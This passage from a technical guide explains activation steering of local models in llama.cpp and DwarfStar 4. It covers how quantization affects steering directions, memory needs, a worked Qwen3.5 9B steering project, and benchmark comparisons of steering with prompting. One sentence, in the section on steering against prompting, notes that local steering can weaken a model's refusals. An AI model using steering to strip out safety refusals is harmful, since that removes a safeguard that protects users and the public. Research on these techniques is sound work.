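The direction that survived at 8 bits would very probably also survive in Q8_0, which has a separate scale for every 32 weights. On a CPU, llama.cpp also rounds the inputs of each multiplication, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Bhandari and Wade describe their activations as staying in 16 bits, but the usual 8-bit mode of bitsandbytes rounds inputs in much the same way, apart from outliers.

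The case for Q4_K_M is good but less certain. Its levels are evenly spaced, unlike NF4's, and it stores a separate offset for each group of 32 weights. It also uses higher precision for the output matrix and for the value and feed-forward output matrices in half of the layers. These features should help, but the NF4 results don't show how much Llama's directions would rotate in a Q4_K_M file. Mistral's drop on GSM8K is weak evidence about how it would perform in Q4_K_M, but it is a reason to test the unsteered model separately.

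The experiment provides no evidence about quantization below 4 bits. Extrapolating from the 8-bit and 4-bit results to Q2_K would be a guess, because Q2_K has only four levels per weight and a Q2_K file also contains tensors in finer formats.

Related evidence from llama.cpp's own formats comes from Wang and colleagues, who edited activations to generate text faster rather than to steer the model. They set the activations nearest to zero to exactly zero and skipped the weights that those activations multiply. The accuracy lost was nearly the same in Q4_K, Q5_K, Q6_K and Q8_0 versions of Llama and Mistral models. Earlier work on the same technique had found that its errors and those of quantization added up roughly independently, even with weights of 2 to 3 bits.

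So quantized models aren't generally fragile to changes in their activations. Steering is a harsher test than zeroing the numbers that matter least, because a steering vector makes a large, coordinated change chosen to alter the output.

Bhandari and Wade also mention an earlier experiment by Chang and Yasin, who steered an 8-bit Gemma 2 2B to improve its answers to factual questions. The experiment shows that steering can work at 8 bits, but it didn't include a 16-bit model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much quantization reduced the effect.

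### How to test a GGUF file directly

A direct test quantizes one 16-bit GGUF file to Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, with `--pure` versions of the last two if the effect of mixing quantization types matters. All the files should run on the same device, because backends round inputs differently.

The cheapest comparison needs no steering. The recorder for probes, from the section on recording, saves the last token's layer outputs for 2,000 statements. Running it on two files and comparing the results gives the size of the error at each layer:

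```python
shape = (2000, 32, 4096)
full  = np.fromfile("f16.f32",    dtype=np.float32).reshape(shape)
small = np.fromfile("q4_k_m.f32", dtype=np.float32).reshape(shape)

err = np.linalg.norm(small - full, axis=2) / np.linalg.norm(full, axis=2)
print(np.median(err, axis=0))        # one number per layer
```

A value of 0.1 at layer 13 means that the typical error is a tenth as long as the activation.

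The control vector generator can make one direction from the 16-bit file and another from the Q4_K_M file, using the same contrast pairs and `--method mean`. The cosine between them is easier to interpret with a baseline, which the published cosines lack. One baseline is the cosine between two directions made from the 16-bit file, each using half of the pairs. If that is 0.95, then a cosine of 0.95 between the 16-bit and Q4_K_M directions shows no more change than choosing different prompts causes.

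For people who download ready-made vectors, the most important test is to compare the quantized file's own vector with the vector from the 16-bit file and a few random ones, all applied to that quantized file. If the 16-bit vector works as well as the file's own at the same strengths, sharing vectors between formats is safe for that model and trait.

Measuring the loss in accuracy takes the most time. A model that gets 85% of 200 questions right has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a test of that size will detect a drop like Mistral's but not a difference of 3 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Testing every file on the same questions also helps, because no file then gets an easier set.

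The program that grades the answers also needs checking. In Bhandari and Wade's experiment, the original grader marked 1,644 correct answers as wrong because it failed to find the final number in the text. A steered model often phrases its answers differently, so a strict grader can make a change in wording look like a loss of ability.

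## Reading and steering models on a home computer

### What fits in memory

Whether someone can steer a model at home depends mostly on whether its weights fit in memory. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Model | 16 bits per weight | 4.5 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 30 billion weights | 60 GB | 16.9 GB |
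| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion weights | 568 GB | 160 GB |

The weight count for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large mixture-of-experts model from 2026, comes from *DwarfStar 4 (DS4)* (2026), a technical report on a program that runs the model. A Q4_K_M file averages about 4.9 bits per weight, so it is about 9% larger than the size in the last column. The KV cache takes additional memory, 1 GiB for 8,192 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

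An 8-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per weight fits on an 8 GB graphics card. At 16 bits it needs a 24 GB card, because a 16 GB card would have almost no room left for the cache. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits also fits on a 24 GB card. At 16 bits it needs something like a Mac with 96 GB, where the graphics processor shares the main memory but by default can use only about three quarters of it, or 72 GB. A PC with 96 GB of ordinary memory can hold the same model, but its processor must read all 60 GB for every token, which takes three quarters of a second at 80 GB a second.

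No ordinary home machine holds DeepSeek V4 Flash at 16 bits, and at 4.5 bits it needs a Mac Studio with 256 GB. The usual home version is a 2-bit file, which takes 81 GB according to DwarfStar's *539hex/ds4*, a user's copy of the program's repository. That works out to 2.3 bits per weight, and it fits on machines with 96 or 128 GB. (A 96 GB Mac has to raise the graphics limit first.)

The same page lists a speed of 26.7 tokens a second for this file on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip. Reading the whole file for every token would require over 2,100 GB a second, but the laptop's memory delivers about 400 GB a second, so each token can use at most about 15 GB of the file. A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its experts but uses only a few of them for each token, which suits computers with a lot of fairly slow memory.

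Steering adds less than a megabyte to any of these figures.

### Loading a GGUF file into PyTorch

A user with enough memory can have PyTorch's hooks back. Hugging Face's Transformers library loads GGUF files for some model families:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "models/llama-3.1-8b", gguf_file="llama-3.1-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf",
    dtype=torch.float16)
```

When Transformers loads a GGUF file, it converts every weight back to an ordinary float. With 16-bit floats, an 8-billion-parameter model grows from 4.5 GB to 16 GB, and a 30-billion-parameter model grows from 17 GB to 60 GB. With 32-bit floats, the 8-billion-parameter model grows to 32 GB.

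The expanded weights keep their rounding errors, so the activations are those of the quantized model. This is useful for checking a recorder on the 4-bit file itself. If PyTorch and llama.cpp run the same Q4_K_M file and still disagree slightly, the difference comes from how llama.cpp rounds activations during multiplication, not from the weights.

When the particular GGUF file doesn't matter, the bitsandbytes library, which Bhandari and Wade used for their steering tests, also gives access to hooks. It loads a model's original weights in 4 bits and leaves the PyTorch objects in place. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes around 5 GB. The library works best on Nvidia cards, and for a small model on one of those cards it is probably easier than anything in llama.cpp. llama.cpp is the better choice on a Mac, for models too big for the graphics card, and for studying the file that people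 run.

### A complete project on Qwen3.5 9B

The goal is to find a direction for the sea, which should make the model mention the sea in answers about other things. The model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, whose Q4_K_M file takes roughly 5.5 GB. It requires llama.cpp build b8416 or later for steering, because earlier builds ignore control vectors for this model family.

**Texts.** The prompts are 72 ordinary questions about bread, bicycles, taxes and so on. `llama-server` answers each one twice, in at most 128 tokens, once with the system message "Work the sea into your answer" and once without. The two answers form a pair. The model runs with thinking mode off, because otherwise it may use up the 128 tokens before it starts to answer.

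This design follows the benchmarks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 pairs, each with one question and two answers.

**Recording.** The recorder processes each question followed by its answer, in the model's chat format but without the system message, so the two texts in a pair differ only in their answers. The server's `/apply-template` endpoint returns the question in this format.

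The `save_last_token` callback needs one change, because the sea can come up anywhere in an answer. In place of the line that copies the last token, this code averages over the answer's tokens:

```cpp
std::vector<float> h(ggml_nelements(t));
ggml_backend_tensor_get(t, h.data(), 0, ggml_nbytes(t));

float * out = rec->rows.data() + layer * rec->width;
std::fill(out, out + rec->width, 0.0f);
const int64_t n = t->ne[1] - rec->start;       // number of answer tokens
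for (int64_t k = rec->start; k < t->ne[1]; k++)
    for (int64_t i = 0; i < rec->width; i++)
        out[i] += h[k * rec->width + i] / n;
```

The new field `rec->start` holds the number of tokens in the question. The next step leaves out the last layer, which comes out as zeros because it keeps only one row.

**Fitting and exporting.** Python computes one direction per layer from 54 pairs and tests it on the other 18:

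```python
L, W = 32, 4096          # compare with n_layer and n_embd in llama.cpp's log
X = np.fromfile("sea.f32", dtype=np.float32).reshape(72, 2, L, W)
fit, held = X[:54], X[54:]                     # second axis: 0 sea, 1 plain

v = {}
for n in range(1, L - 1):
    d = (fit[:, 0, n] - fit[:, 1, n]).mean(axis=0)
    v[n] = d / np.linalg.norm(d)
    sea, plain = held[:, 0, n] @ v[n], held[:, 1, n] @ v[n]
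    auroc = (sea[:, None] > plain[None, :]).mean()
    length = np.linalg.norm(held[:, 1, n], axis=1).mean()
    print(n, auroc, length)

save("sea.gguf", {14: v[14]})
```

The `save` function comes from the section on making control vectors. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sea answer scores higher than a randomly chosen plain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

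Several layers will probably have an AUROC close to 1, so it is a poor way to choose between them. Wu and colleagues steered two Gemma 2 models at two layers each, and the earlier layer worked better in both models, layer 10 of 26 in the smaller one and layer 20 of 42 in the larger. Layer 14 of 32 is at a similar relative depth.

**Steering.** If the script prints a length of 40 for layer 14, a push of 0.3 times that length is 12:

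```
llama-server -m qwen3.5-9b-Q4_K_M.gguf -ngl 99 \
    --control-vector-scaled sea.gguf:12 --control-vector-layer-range 14 14
```

The printed length is a little low, because averaging over tokens shortens a vector, so 12 is a cautious start.

**Measuring.** Take 20 new questions and collect answers from six versions of the model: unsteered, steered at four strengths, and unsteered with the system message about the sea. That is 120 answers, or about six minutes at 40 tokens a second. A second, unsteered server can act as the judge. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the sea (*C*), for relevance to the question (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). Wu and colleagues combine the three marks with a harmonic mean:

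score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

The score is 0 if any mark is 0, so a fluent answer that talks only about the sea and ignores the question gets 0. Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. Choosing the best strength on ten of the questions and reporting its score on the other ten, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids overstating how well the vector works. A 9-billion-parameter model isn't a very good judge, so it helps to mark 20 answers by hand and compare. The random-direction control described earlier applies here too.

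Only the recording step needs a compiler. Generating the answers, steering and judging all use the stock server, and the rest uses NumPy and the `gguf` package. Rust users can record the layers with llama_cpp_4 and do the averaging afterwards. The stock vector generator can't replace the recorder here because the words of the two answers don't line up.

### DwarfStar 4

DwarfStar 4, or DS4, is a program by Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, the creator of the Redis database. It appeared in May 2026 and had 7,106 stars on GitHub by 11 May, according to *DwarfStar 4*, its entry in ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects. Its first version ran only DeepSeek V4 Flash. antirez wrote on his blog that he built it in a week with the help of GPT-5.5, and that it was the first time he had used a local model for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT.

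DwarfStar isn't quite the stripped-down llama.cpp that Goedecke calls it. According to its README, *ds4*, it doesn't link to ggml, though it adapts some of ggml's quantization code and kernels. It also runs only GGUF files the project makes for it. The page for one of these, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF*, warns that the file won't load in llama.cpp, Ollama or LM Studio.

DwarfStar is built mainly for Macs with at least 96 GB of memory. It also runs on Nvidia cards, including the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, and on AMD's Strix Halo machines. Macs with 64 GB can run it more slowly by keeping part of the model on the SSD. The 2-bit files round only the weights of the experts that the router chooses between, and keep the attention and router weights at higher precision. The README still describes the software as beta quality.

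#### How its steering works

DS4's *Directional Steering* gives the formula

*y′* = *y* − *s* (*v* · *y*) *v*

where *v* is a direction of length 1. By default, *y* is the output of each layer's feed-forward block before it joins the residual stream. Users can also steer the attention output, which is more fragile. The file holds one direction of 4,096 numbers for each of the 43 layers, about 0.7 MB in all.

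Taking the dot product with *v* on both sides shows how this edit differs from a control vector:

*v* · *y′* = (1 − *s*) (*v* · *y*)

so DwarfStar multiplies whatever amount of the direction is already there. A strength of 1 removes it, −1 doubles it, and 2 reverses its sign. A token with none of the direction doesn't change.

A strength of −1 doubles *v* · *y*, which moves *y* away from the trait at any token where *v* · *y* is negative. It raises 3 to 6 but lowers −2 to −4. The method that produces *v* compares two sets of prompts and doesn't guarantee that *v* · *y* is positive in an ordinary answer, so the user has to try both signs.

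#### The verbosity example

The example in the repository uses 100 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt asks for information tersely and the other asks for the same information in detail. A script uses the mean method to compute one direction per layer from these pairs. The `ds4` program loads the directions with `--dir-steering-file`, and `--dir-steering-ffn` sets the steering strength.

DS4's documentation lists the answer lengths for two questions:

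| Question | Strength | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Why databases use indexes | −1 | 67 |
| | 0 | 136 |
| | 1 | 140 |
| What DNS does | 0 | 44 |
| | 2 | 171 |

Doubling the terse direction halved the length of the first answer, while removing it had almost no effect. At strengths of −2 or −3, the model fell into repetition on some prompts. Bhandari and Wade got smaller reductions from every model they tested before it broke down, and the model here was probably the 2-bit one, well below the precision they tested. But this demonstration used only two questions. The repository includes a script that runs a fixed set of prompts at several strengths, which would give better evidence.

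DwarfStar now also steers GLM 5.3 Flash. In a chat, the `/steer` command changes the strength for new tokens without rebuilding the KV cache, which the stock llama.cpp server can't do. As in llama.cpp, the cache still holds values computed at the old strength, so a fair comparison of two strengths needs a new conversation for each.

### Ollama, LM Studio and other front ends

Most people who run GGUF models use a desktop program or a Python package, and these offer little support for steering. Ollama and LM Studio use llama.cpp for many models, but neither seems to offer a setting for control vectors or a way to attach the callback. The same is probably true of KoboldCpp. These programs change often, so their current settings are worth checking.

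The Python package llama-cpp-python gives programs more access. A program can use its low-level module to reach both the callback and the control-vector function, and can pass the latter a NumPy array. The package's ordinary `Llama` class doesn't seem to have an option for either.

The simplest way around all this is to keep the chat program and connect it to `llama-server`. The server uses the same web protocol as OpenAI's service, and many chat programs let the user enter a server address. If the server is started with the control vector, every answer in the chat program is steered.

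### Steering against prompting

Goedecke lists three reasons why few people steer. AI labs can train a model to behave as they want, people who use models through an online service can't access the activations, and a prompt can do most of what steering does more easily. Good local models remove the second reason. The third still applies, and prompts need little memory or compute. A 20-token instruction in Llama 3.1 8B takes 2.5 MiB of KV cache, and the model processes it once.

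He therefore looks for things a prompt can't express. One candidate is intelligence, since telling a current model that it is an expert no longer helps. He doubts that a vector for it exists. Replacing GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model of the same design would improve the answers, but only because the stronger model would be producing them. The other candidate is something that takes many tokens to describe, such as a whole codebase, though he expects that to need fine-tuning. His readers pointed out that local steering can also weaken a model's refusals.

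In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested his third reason in early 2025, before he wrote. They took 500 concepts and asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, to work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. They also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Detecting (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
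| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference of means, the method in the sea project, was as good as a prompt at reading but far worse at steering. The probe's direction was just as good at reading and even worse at steering, so a direction that classifies well may steer poorly. The principal component's low score is weak evidence about llama.cpp's `pca` method, because Wu and colleagues computed theirs from the positive examples alone and subtracted the average first.

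Prompting also gained more from a bigger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference of means stayed between 0.16 and 0.32. Current models follow instructions much better than either Gemma, so the gap between the two methods is probably wider today.

Later methods have closed some of this gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought sparse autoencoders almost level with LoRA fine-tuning by using labelled data to choose the features, but LoRA itself scored only 0.615 in AxBench. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* trains the steering to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and it compares well with prompting on the same benchmark.

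Whether steering beats prompting also depends on the trait. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that beat the other steering methods in all 12 tests. Prompting still did better on AxBench's topics, but the new method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. This may be because it is easier to ask a model for a topic than to ask it to be more truthful.

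A stronger effect can also cost more elsewhere, which is what Yang and colleagues measured in October 2026. They compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma 2 models and combined eleven side effects into one number, covering language quality, ability and safety. No steering method got more of the concept into the answers than a prompt without also doing more damage. These are their results for the small model on English questions, each on a scale where the maximum is 2:

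| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Prompt-imitating steering, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The prompt-imitating method comes from *Steer Like the LLM*. Its answers expressed the concept most strongly, but they lost over four times as much relevance as those from the better prompt. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept that loss. The second row matters for home experiments because comparing a vector with a hasty prompt makes the vector look better than it is.

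The figures for the difference of means probably underestimate how well the method can work. Yang and colleagues steered both models at layer 20, which is late in the small model's 26 layers. In AxBench, the same method scored 0.178 at layer 20 and 0.297 at layer 10. Prompting scored about 0.7 in both comparisons.
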